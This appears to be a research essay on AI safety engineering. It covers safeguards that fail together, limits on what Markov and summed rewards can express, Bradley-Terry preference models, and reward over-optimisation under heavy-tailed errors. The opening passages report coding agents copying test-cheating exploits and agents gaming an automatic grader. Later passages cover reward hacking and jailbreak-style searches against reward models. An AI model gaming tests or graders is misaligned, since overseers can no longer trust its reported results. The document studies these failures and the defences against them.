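The 94% figure comes from a single model, gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated readily. When lone agents were told only that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 44% of them cheated. Vaid therefore also planted records that differed only in the number of accepted cheats. Increasing that number from zero to one raised cheating from 44% to 96% in gpt-5.6-luna, from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1, and from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

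Rejecting a cheat did not always stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. The reviewer would presumably have rejected most of those attempts too, but each new attempt is another chance to miss one. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came before the system accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, while 82% copied an accepted one.

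Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time and the others 2%. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. In other experiments, agents moved on to a second problem within the same conversation, this time with no teammates' code to read. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

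All the tasks involved programming with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. But cheating has also spread from an agent that discovered it unprompted. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a Google DeepMind simulation in which 100 agents worked on 71 problems. After they had solved 37, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. A way to exploit it spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had the other 34 marked as solved.

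### Safeguards that differ in kind

These results are a reason to avoid relying on similar models, but safeguards of different kinds can fail almost independently. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) found that a set of fixed rules and a language-model judge together missed 1.3% of harmful actions, close to the 1.4% predicted by multiplying their individual miss rates. Two language-model judges together missed 5.2%, compared with a predicted 1.1%. The test did not include attackers who adapted to the safeguards, so it doesn't show how well the combination of rules and judge would work against them.

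Safeguards that look different may still work in similar ways. Goel and colleagues give the example of unlearning, which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Researchers had proposed it as a complement to training models to refuse, but later work found that the two had similar effects.

Layering can also help when failures are far from independent. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-defence program without communicating. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated this with 48 programs written by AI agents and a million random tests. At least two programs failed on 429 of the tests, compared with 115 expected under independence. Ron and colleagues traced many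 of these failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

Even so, combining three programs by majority vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have been below one. But 68% of the possible trios never failed, while the rest averaged about 416 failures, slightly more than a single program did on its own. A developer would have to test a trio to know which group it was in.

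Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, the share was below 30%.

Mixing strong and weak models can also reduce dependence. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six frontier judges, the effective number of votes rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok had the most accurate majority vote, at 93.3% compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel, so a more independent panel isn't necessarily more accurate.

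### Measuring dependence

To measure how often safeguards fail together, a developer has to run all of them on the same labelled cases, including cases that another safeguard has already stopped. Nogueira and colleagues compare the number of joint failures with the number expected by chance. If two safeguards fail on F₁ and F₂ of T cases, and their failures are independent, the expected number of joint failures is F₁F₂/T. For example, if each fails on 100 of 1,000 attacks, we would expect about 10 joint failures, with a standard deviation of about 2.8. Observing 55 would be overwhelming evidence of dependence, and would correspond to a correlation of 0.5.

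This test treats all cases as equally difficult. Repeating it separately for easy and hard cases can show whether difficulty explains the dependence, but the safeguards will still fail together on the hard ones. The overall joint miss rate is therefore the better figure for a safety case.

Refuting independence takes far less testing than confirming it. If a common cause makes all ten safeguards fail on 1% of attacks, a test of 300 randomly chosen attacks has about a 95% chance of including at least one such failure. The rule of three implies that confirming a joint failure rate of one in ten billion would take about 30 billion attacks without a joint failure.

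When engineers lack enough data, they estimate β using expert judgement or a checklist of what the components share. Rausand and Lundteigen report that one standard 37-question checklist has been criticised because some questions are ambiguous and the scores seem arbitrary. An AI developer could still use such a checklist to decide which combinations of safeguards to test first, starting with those that share a base model or training data.

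## Reward as a sum over steps, goals and preferences

Reward training maximises a single number, which developers usually build by adding up rewards over the steps of a task and scores for different goals. They combine many people's preferences with a formula in which log-odds add. A safety case that relies on this training assumes that the trained objective can express what people want. If it can't, more data and longer training won't help. This problem is separate from errors in a learned reward.

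### Adding over time

In reinforcement learning, an agent in state s takes an action a, receives a reward R(s, a) and moves to another state. It tries to maximise the *return*, which is usually a discounted sum:

G = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.9, rewards of 2, 3 and −1 give a return of 2 + 2.7 − 0.81 = 3.89. If the outcome depends on chance, the agent maximises the average return. The reward is normally *Markov*, meaning it depends on the current step and not on how the agent got there.

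The *reward hypothesis*, due to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what this requires. They start from a person's preferences among histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and among lotteries over histories. A Markov reward can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

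- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: replacing part of A and an equal part of B with the same chance of C doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
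- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same first step before A and B multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step.

The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They guarantee a utility u for each complete history, such that the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher average utility. Any such utility is already a sum of rewards, if each step pays the amount by which it raises the utility. But that payment may depend on everything that happened before. The fifth axiom removes this dependence. For a first step t followed by A or B, it says that

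u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

This gives u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A), the discounted sum written one step at a time, with a discount that may vary between steps.

### Acting the same way in both rooms

Some simple goals violate the fifth axiom. Suppose an agent passes through two rooms, going left or right in each, and its designer wants it to go either left in both or right in both. Let a and b be the rewards for left and right in the first room, and c and d the corresponding rewards in the second.

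- Left-left must beat left-right, so a + γc > a + γd, which means c > d.
- Right-right must beat right-left, so b + γd > b + γc, which means d > c.

No numbers satisfy both conditions, because the value of going left in the second room depends on what the agent did in the first. The fifth axiom allows the first step to weaken a later preference but not to reverse it.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, used the opposite version of this example, in which the agent must act differently in the two states. They considered three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies (a policy fixes what the agent does in each state), a ranking of policies, and a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each, they found an environment and a task that no Markov reward can express. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, restate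 the result for acceptable policies as if every finite environment had such a task. That is too strong, because in an environment with a single state the designer can reward the acceptable actions.

Inexpressible tasks are not rare. When Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, Markov rewards could almost never express all of them. The share they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists, but it needs a full description of the environment. Even if a task is expressible in each of several environments separately, there may be no single reward that works in all of them. A reward designed for the training environment may therefore not express the same task elsewhere.

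How much this matters depends on what the designer needs. As Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out, a Markov reward can make any single deterministic policy optimal. In the two rooms, a reward of 1 for each left turn makes left-left the best policy, and left-left is acceptable. But with γ = 0.9, the four policies have these returns:

| Policy | Acceptable? | Return |
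|---|---|---|
| Left-left | Yes | 1.9 |
| Left-right | No | 1 |
| Right-left | No | 0.9 |
| Right-right | Yes | 0 |

The reward ranks an acceptable policy last, below both unacceptable ones. This misranking is harmless if training finds the best policy. Skalse and Abate argue that it usually doesn't in complex environments, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly.

### Risk, limits and keeping options open

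Skalse and Abate proved similar results for several kinds of goal that matter for safety, including caution about risk. A cautious person might prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. For a single choice, taking the square root of each reward captures this preference, since √5 is 2.24 and half of √11 is 1.66. Over many steps, the square root has to apply to the total, because whether a gamble is worth taking depends on how much the agent already has. They showed that if γ is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank every conceivable sequence of steps the same way, one return is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. Taking the square root preserves the ranking but does not simply rescale and shift the return, so no Markov reward has a return equal to the square root of another's on every sequence.

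Limits on average harm cause a different problem. Suppose a developer wants a system to be as useful as possible while keeping average harm at or below 1:

| Option | Usefulness | Average harm | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| B | 2 | 2 | No |
| Half A, half doing nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Half B, half doing nothing | 1 | 1 | Yes |

The developer prefers A to B, but prefers B to A once each is mixed with the same chance of doing nothing. This violates the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that biological goals often take this form, as minimum requirements rather than quantities to maximise.

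Skalse and Abate also discuss *modal* goals, which concern what an agent could do, such as always being able to return to its starting state, whether or not it ever does. In a known environment, the designer can penalise every state from which the agent cannot return, but listing these states requires knowledge that the agent was supposed to gain by learning. No single reward expresses a modal goal in every environment, unless the modal part makes no real difference. Much research on preventing AI systems from causing side effects concerns goals of this kind. Telling an agent to avoid states close to an accident may also be safer than telling it only to avoid accidents, because a training simulation may understate the risk.

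### Adding memory

A reward function can express many of these goals if the state contains more information. In the two rooms, the designer only needs to record the agent's first turn in the state and reward a second turn that matches it. To make an agent cautious about its total reward, the designer can put the running total in the state and, at each step, give a reward equal to the increase in the total's square root. Without discounting, these new rewards add up to the square root of the final total.

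This reply is especially strong for chatbots. If the state is the whole text so far, there is only one way to reach each state, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their result on risk need not hold in such a tree-shaped environment. A reward for a finished answer can depend on the complete text in any way. The reply applies less easily to agents that work for days, since they may drop old text from their context and can affect files or people that the text doesn't describe.

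Memory also makes learning harder. With two possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are about a million sequences of actions, so the agent will rarely see the same history twice. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective. Some use a small memory of past events, and others use logical formulas containing words such as "always" and "until". The most expressive ones can represent every objective that those below them in the comparison can, but the researchers suspect that nobody can optimise them efficiently in general. They also note that many methods for learning a reward from people assume that the reward is Markov.

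Even with a longer memory, a limit on average harm cannot be expressed as a single reward. The limit violates the independence axiom, which preferences must satisfy even to be represented by a utility function over complete histories. Some theorists would conclude that the goal is irrational. A developer who still wants such a limit can use a constrained optimisation algorithm, which maximises one reward while keeping another above a threshold.

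### Adding goals together

Developers usually want a system to meet several goals, such as being helpful and harmless. The simplest method is to give each goal a reward and maximise a weighted sum of the rewards. Skalse and Abate proved that a single Markov reward can express a rule for trading off several expected returns only if a weighted sum of the original rewards also expresses it.

Suppose there are three possible answers, each with a score for helpfulness and one for harmlessness:

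| Answer | Scores | Equal weights | Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful only | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Harmless only | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Balanced | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, the balanced answer always scores 0.4. The larger weight is at least 0.5, so one of the extreme answers always scores higher than the balanced one.

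The reason is a lack of convexity. The balanced answer, at (0.4, 0.4), lies below the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), whose midpoint (0.5, 0.5) is better on both goals. If the balanced answer scored (0.6, 0.6), it would lie above the line, and equal weights would select it. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) raises this problem in reply to an earlier paper, which argued that maximising a single reward is enough to produce intelligence and that such a reward can represent weighted combinations of goals.

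A model that chooses between the two extreme answers at random, with equal probability, averages 0.5 on each goal, which beats the balanced answer on both. A developer who cares only about averages can therefore ignore the balanced answer. But this model gives a harmful answer half the time and a useless one the other half, so averages are the wrong measure for a developer who needs every answer to be acceptable.

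For single answers, the developer can use the lower of the two scores as the reward, which is still one number and selects the balanced answer. This is harder over many steps. Suppose that at each step an agent can earn a point for one goal or the other. To raise the lower total, it has to know which goal is behind, and a Markov reward without memory cannot depend on that. Skalse and Abate suggest instead training on a smooth approximation of the minimum of the separate rewards' expected returns.

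Strict priorities are another case, such as when a developer wants safety to come first and usefulness to count only between equally safe options. Suppose safety is 0 or 1, usefulness runs from 0 to 100, and safety has a weight of 101. A certainly safe option then always beats a certainly unsafe one. But an extra 0.5% chance of being unsafe lowers the expected score by only about 0.5 points, so a one-point gain in usefulness outweighs it. Any finite weight sets an exchange rate between safety and usefulness, so it can't represent a strict priority, which violates continuity.

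Vamplew and colleagues argue that keeping the rewards separate would make advanced AI safer. It would also let an agent adapt quickly if people changed their priorities, because the agent would already have learned how its actions affect each goal. But someone still has to choose the rule for combining the goals, and keeping the rewards separate does not determine which rule is right.

### Adding people's preferences together

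Many developers learn the reward from people. Annotators see two answers to a prompt and choose the better one, and a *reward model* learns to give the chosen answers higher scores. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Here r is the reward, and the training loss is −ln P(chosen answer beats rejected answer). Dividing by the probability that B wins and taking the logarithm gives

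ln[P(A beats B) / P(B beats A)] = r(A) − r(B)

The log-odds therefore add along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B two times in three, the odds are 2 to 1. If B also beats C two times in three, the model predicts odds of 4 to 1 for A over C, or a probability of 80%.

Three people with perfectly consistent preferences can break this rule:

| Person | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
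| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of three people prefer answer A to B, and two prefer B to C. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those two comparisons would predict that A beats C 80% of the time, but only one person prefers A to C, so A wins 33% of the time. The majority preferences form a cycle. With equally many votes on each pair, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair.

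According to *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), an exact Bradley–Terry reward exists if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle. Here they sum to 3 × ln 2, or about 2.08, so no exact reward exists. A different formula for turning rewards into probabilities would not help, because *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that no reward can always score the majority's choice higher when majority preferences are cyclic.

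Researchers know that the model is a simplification. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the model is useful because it gives a simple loss, and that it doesn't imply that human values are single numbers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's assumptions, including transitivity and no differences between annotators, and says they are often violated. The model is still the most common basis for training reward models, according to the textbook-style *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

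People's preferences can also differ without forming a cycle. If 60% of people want brief answers and 40% want detailed ones, the reward for brevity is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A model that maximises this reward gives everyone brief answers. The gap would be the same if every person slightly preferred brevity and chose it six times in ten.

Collecting more pairwise votes cannot always distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. Suppose half the population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if everyone were indifferent and chose at random. If people instead picked their favourite of the three, B would get no votes from the divided population and a third of the votes from the indifferent one. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying such hidden groups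 requires rankings of at least three answers.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions the standard method's assumptions that each annotator has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining the votes recovers the true signal. Some annotators may have no preference until asked to choose, in which case their votes measure little.

### How far real votes depart from the model

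The largest recent test, *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.8 million votes on 129 models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two language models. The votes were collected from April 2023 to August 2024. Log-odds did not simply add when the models were related. With unrelated models as the baseline, the log-odds between versions of the same model were 1.37 times what Bradley–Terry predicts, which turns a predicted win rate of 70% into 76%. The multiplier was 1.26 for different sizes of one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company.

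For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the decisive votes between them, while their results against other models implied a win rate of 60.3%. A likely reason is that people compare similar answers on the few details that differ, so a small advantage is easier to notice.

This departure is real, but correcting for it moved no language model by more than three places in the rankings. A statistical model that allows cycles reduced the prediction loss by at most about 0.02%, and did worse than plain Bradley–Terry at predicting pairs it was not fitted to. On this evidence, cycles are not a major feature of people's overall choices between language models.

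The result doesn't carry over directly to reward models, which score individual answers to a prompt. Their training data often include pairs of answers from the same language model, which are closely related. Bakshi and colleagues suspect that the same distortion occurs with these pairs, but their evidence is inconclusive. In a set of human choices between summaries, votes on pairs from the same model were 1.17 times as decisive as predicted, but the effect was not clear in the training portion alone.

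Smaller studies have reported cycles. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found one among three older models in Arena data (RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B and GPT4All-13B-snoozy). But a cycle in observed win rates can be due to chance. If three models are equally good and each pair has a random winner, the results form a cycle a quarter of the time.

The opposite mistake is to treat a failure to find cycles as proof that there are none. Toyoda (2026) notes in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* that the usual tests assume transitivity and look for evidence against it, so they often fail to reject it when the dataset is small. Toyoda's test assumes that transitivity fails, so rejecting that assumption is evidence for transitivity. But the test checks only whether majority choices form a consistent order. In the earlier example,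 they would do so even if A beat C only 51% of the time, whereas Bradley–Terry requires 80%.

AI judges, which many developers use in place of human annotators, can also produce cycles. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found them both when the models under comparison were close in quality and when they were far apart. *ELSPR* (2025) suggests that judges may be unable to tell similar answers apart, or may have to weigh conflicting criteria. Suppose a judge prefers whichever answer is better on at least two of three criteria:

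| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Response A beats B on accuracy and clarity, B beats C on accuracy and tone, and C beats A on clarity and tone. A single judge who always prefers the response that wins on more of these three criteria will therefore have cyclic preferences, without any disagreement between people.

Evidence of disagreement among human annotators is stronger than evidence of cycles. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites PRISM, a study of 1,500 people from 75 countries, which found that preferences between AI answers are subjective and depend on context. It argues that some disagreement reflects different values, not just error. If so, averaging the votes determines whose values count rather than removing noise.

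### Alternatives to a single score

Some alternatives replace each answer's single score with a vector. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) introduced one of these, the General Preference Model. In its simplest version, each vector is a point on a circle, and the log-odds that one answer beats another are proportional to the sine of the angle from the first to the second. Three answers spaced 120 degrees apart then form a cycle. If the constant of proportionality is 1, each answer beats the next about 70% of the time.

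But no point on that circle beats all three answers at once, so this version cannot represent an answer that is better than every answer in a cycle of mediocre ones. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) solves this by adding an ordinary reward difference to the cyclic part. With a small Gemma model, this raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 1.23%. The small gain fits the Arena results, where allowing for cycles also made little difference.

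Another approach drops the reward and trains a model to win comparisons directly. The aim is a *Nash equilibrium*, a way of answering that no alternative beats more than half the time on average. In the three-person cycle, the equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time. This deals with cycles but not with an outvoted minority. If 60% of people prefer brief answers, the equilibrium is to always give brief answers.

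Methods for divided preferences try to keep information about the disagreement. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains on vote shares, so a 3–2 vote counts as 60% instead of a plain win. Other methods learn separate rewards for different groups. One of these, MaxMin-RLHF, applies the rule of maximising the lowest score to groups of people instead of goals, so it aims to do well for the group it serves worst.

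To claim that a single reward can express people's preferences, a developer needs data that could show otherwise. A dataset with only one comparison per prompt cannot contain a cycle, and one with only one vote per comparison cannot show disagreement. The Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), includes 2,582 prompts that at least ten people each annotated, so it can show disagreement. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* points out that even votes that fit Bradley–Terry exactly can come from a habit of favouring concise answers or familiar formats. The reward model will then learn the habit as if it were what people want on reflection.

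## Measured reward as true value plus error

Even if some reward could express what people want, the one a developer trains on contains mistakes. Clark and Amodei described a famous case in 2016, in which an agent got a high score in a racing game without completing the course. The simplest way to describe such mistakes is another sum:

U = V + X

Here U is the proxy reward for an output, V is its true value, and X is the error. The training program receives only U. If U goes up by 10, V may have gone up by 10, stayed the same or fallen.

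Developers who train models on human preferences commonly subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the original one. The reward model learned from answers like the original model's, so its scores should be most accurate for similar answers. Staying close to the original model is therefore supposed to limit the harm a wrong reward can do. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows mathematically that whether it does depends on how often the reward has extreme errors and whether the errors are related to the true value.

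### What the penalty measures

The penalty uses the KL divergence. If the original model gives answer y with probability Q(y) and the trained model gives it with probability P(y), then

KL = sum over answers of P(y) × ln[P(y)/Q(y)]

If a model originally chose between two answers equally often and now picks the first 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), or about 0.37 nats. Training then maximises

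average U − β × KL

where a larger β keeps the model closer to the original. The best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(U/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Many developers adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target.

A small divergence rules out large changes in common behaviour but limits rare behaviour much less. Suppose the original model does something harmful once in a billion answers. A trained model could do it in about 6% of answers and still have a divergence of only 1 nat from the original, because the formula multiplies the logarithm of this 59-million-fold increase by 0.06. Whether training leads to such an increase depends on how much reward the harmful answers receive.

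### Light-tailed errors

Suppose the original model's scores follow a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Shifting the whole bell curve raises the mean by m with the least KL divergence from the original model, m²/2 nats. Raising the mean by 10 therefore requires at least 50 nats, even if the new model only adds probability to rare, very high-scoring answers.

Now let V and X be independent standard Gaussians. Training optimizes only their sum, so it raises both means equally. With β = 0.1, each mean rises by 10 and the proxy reward rises by 20, so half the measured improvement is real. The divergence is 100 nats. If the error had four times the variance of the true value, a fifth of the improvement would be real. In both cases, weakening the penalty still increases the true value.

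Kwa and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Suppose V and X are independent and light-tailed, meaning that extreme values are at least about as rare as under an exponential distribution. If V also has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit as β approaches zero. Optimising the wrong reward then still gets people what they want.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The result changes if extreme scores are more common. Suppose the original model's average score is 0, and the probability of a score above t is t⁻² for large t. A score above 10,000 then turns up once in 100 million answers. If training raises this to one answer in 1,000 and leaves the model otherwise almost unchanged, the average score rises by at least 0.001 × 10,000 = 10. The cost is

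0.001 × ln(0.001/0.00000001) + 0.999 × ln(0.999) ≈ 0.01 nats

The same increase costs 50 nats with Gaussian scores. Going farther into the tail makes it cheaper still:

| Threshold | Probability of a higher score | Rise in average score | Cost in nats | Cost with Gaussian scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ → 10⁻³ | at least 10 | 0.01 | 50 |
| 1 million | 10⁻¹² → 10⁻⁵ | at least 10 | 0.00015 | 50 |
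| 1 billion | 10⁻¹⁸ → 10⁻⁶ | at least 1,000 | 0.00003 | 500,000 |

The general proof follows the same steps. Raising the average by c requires putting a probability of about c/t above the threshold t, which adds at most about (c/t) × ln(1/tail probability) of KL divergence. For an exponential tail, e⁻ᵗ, the logarithm is t, so the divergence stays at c however large t is. For any heavier tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero. For a Gaussian, the logarithm grows like t²/2, so more extreme answers require more divergence. This is why Kwa and colleagues define a heavy tail as one that falls more slowly than every exponential.

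If the true value V is light-tailed, a move with such a small divergence can raise its average only slightly. For a standard Gaussian V, a divergence of 0.01 nats can change the average by at most about 0.14, and one of 0.00003 nats by less than 0.01. Almost all of the increase in U therefore comes from X. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

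The name is a little misleading, since the resulting model is about as useful as the original and not necessarily dangerous. But the theorem assumes that V is light-tailed. If the harm from outputs is also heavy-tailed, the same arithmetic applies to it, and one answer in 1,000 could do enough damage to outweigh the other 999.

The argument also applies to language models because a suitable choice of next-token probabilities can produce any distribution over complete answers. It shows only that a bad solution exists, and training may not find it. In the first row of the table, a training run that samples a million answers has only a 1% chance of producing one that scores above 10,000, though it has a 63% chance of producing one that scores above 1,000 and could learn from it. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence would both keep growing, which might let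 V grow too.

Kwa and colleagues are more pessimistic about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target. With a budget of 5 nats, a standard Gaussian V can rise by at most about 3.2, while the gain from exploiting errors has no limit. Once exploits account for most of the reward, the model gains more by making them more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers. This argument is informal, and they did not train a model to test it.

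### Selecting answers by score

The problem isn't specific to the KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues also analysed a simpler procedure, which keeps only answers whose score is above a threshold. The table shows the average true value of the answers it keeps when V is a standard Gaussian. The error is independent of V and is either a standard Gaussian too or exceeds x with probability x⁻² for every x above 1:

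| Lowest score accepted | Gaussian error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

Stricter selection always helps when the errors are Gaussian, but when they are heavy-tailed, mild selection helps and strict selection undoes the benefit. The chance of a true value above 10 is less than one in 10²³, while the chance of an error above 10 is one in 100. From a score above 10, we can therefore infer that the error was large, but almost nothing about the answer's quality. A developer who saw mild selection work and made it stricter would lose most of the improvement while the scores kept rising.

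### Tests on two reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project and Starling 7B-alpha, have heavy-tailed errors. Errors are hard to observe because nobody knows the true value of each answer, so the team looked at the models' scores instead. Light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are also light-tailed.

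They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The OpenAssistant scores were roughly Gaussian, and so were Starling's scores for the Llama texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The Llama texts are the better guide because reward training doesn't start from a model that writes random tokens.

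A sample of 16,000 is too small to show how answers that turn up once in 100 million would score, so they also searched for high-scoring token sequences, using a method designed for finding jailbreaks. The best sequence scored 2.24, while the Llama model's answers averaged 0.33. The model would write that sequence with a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A new model that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original, and its average score would be only about 0.02 higher. With the same divergence, it could instead always give an answer that scored in the top 1 in 600,000 of the original model's answers.

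This is the opposite of the heavy-tailed example, where a large gain came with almost no penalty. But the search covered very few of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Strictly speaking, no reward model with a limited input length can be heavy-tailed, because it has finitely many inputs and therefore a highest score. Whether training can exploit that score depends on how high it is and how common the answers that earn it are.

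### Limiting the effect of extreme scores

The most direct fix is to clip the scores. If every score must lie between −10 and 10, moving 0.1% of the probability to the highest score can raise the average by at most 0.02. Clipping works well if the extreme scores are errors, but it introduces a new error if they are accurate. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, which would have no reason to prefer a moderate loss to a huge one if both received the same reward.

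Another option is to leave the model unchanged, sample n answers to each prompt and use the one with the highest score. This *best-of-n* method makes any answer at most n times as likely as it is in a single sample. In the earlier example, choosing the best of 100 would produce a score above 10,000 at most once in a million prompts, whereas a KL penalty allows one in 1,000 at a divergence of 0.01 nats.

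A third approach changes the way the penalty measures distance. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with the *Rényi divergence* of order α, where α is greater than 1:

Rényi = 1/(α − 1) × ln[sum over answers of P(y) × (P(y)/Q(y))^(α − 1)]

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while the Rényi divergence averages a power of the ratio and then takes the logarithm. A huge increase in the probability of a few answers therefore counts for much more in the Rényi divergence. As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence approaches the KL divergence.

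With α = 2, the first move in the earlier table has a divergence of 4.6 nats instead of 0.01. The second also has a divergence of 4.6 nats, so moving farther into the tail no longer reduces the divergence needed for the same gain. The best solution changes too. With a KL penalty and β = 1, an answer scoring 20 gets 22,000 times as large a boost as one scoring 10. With α = 2, the boost is proportional to how far the score exceeds a threshold, and answers below the threshold get zero probability. If the threshold is 0, the answer scoring 20 gets only twice the boost of the one scoring 10.

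Zhang and colleagues proved that limiting the Rényi divergence also limits the rise in proxy reward, as long as the probability of a score above t falls at least as fast as exp(−tᶿ), up to constants, for some positive θ. Values of θ below 1 give heavy tails, so the theorem covers many cases where the KL penalty fails. It doesn't cover power laws such as t⁻². With a tail of t⁻¹·⁵, the Rényi divergence of order 2 fails in the same way as KL. Making scores above 100 million more likely can raise the average by at least 10 with a divergence of only about 0.01 nats, and higher thresholds require even less. A higher order would prevent this, but developers rarely know the shape of the tail well enough to choose one.

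The theorem also bounds only the proxy reward. That reward cannot grow without limit, but the true value could still stay the same or fall.

### Over-optimisation in training

Zhang and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters for up to 1,500 steps to see what happens to quality. A small reward model provided the proxy reward. A stronger one, not used in training, provided the "gold" score that stood in for true value. Since reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, they created heavy tails by raising the absolute value of each score to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. With a power of 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561, but the answers keep the same order.

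With the KL penalty and these stretched scores, the proxy reward generally kept rising as the model moved away from the original, but the gold score rose at first and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the gold score typically rose and levelled off. Adding heavy-tailed noise to the scores instead of stretching them gave the same pattern.

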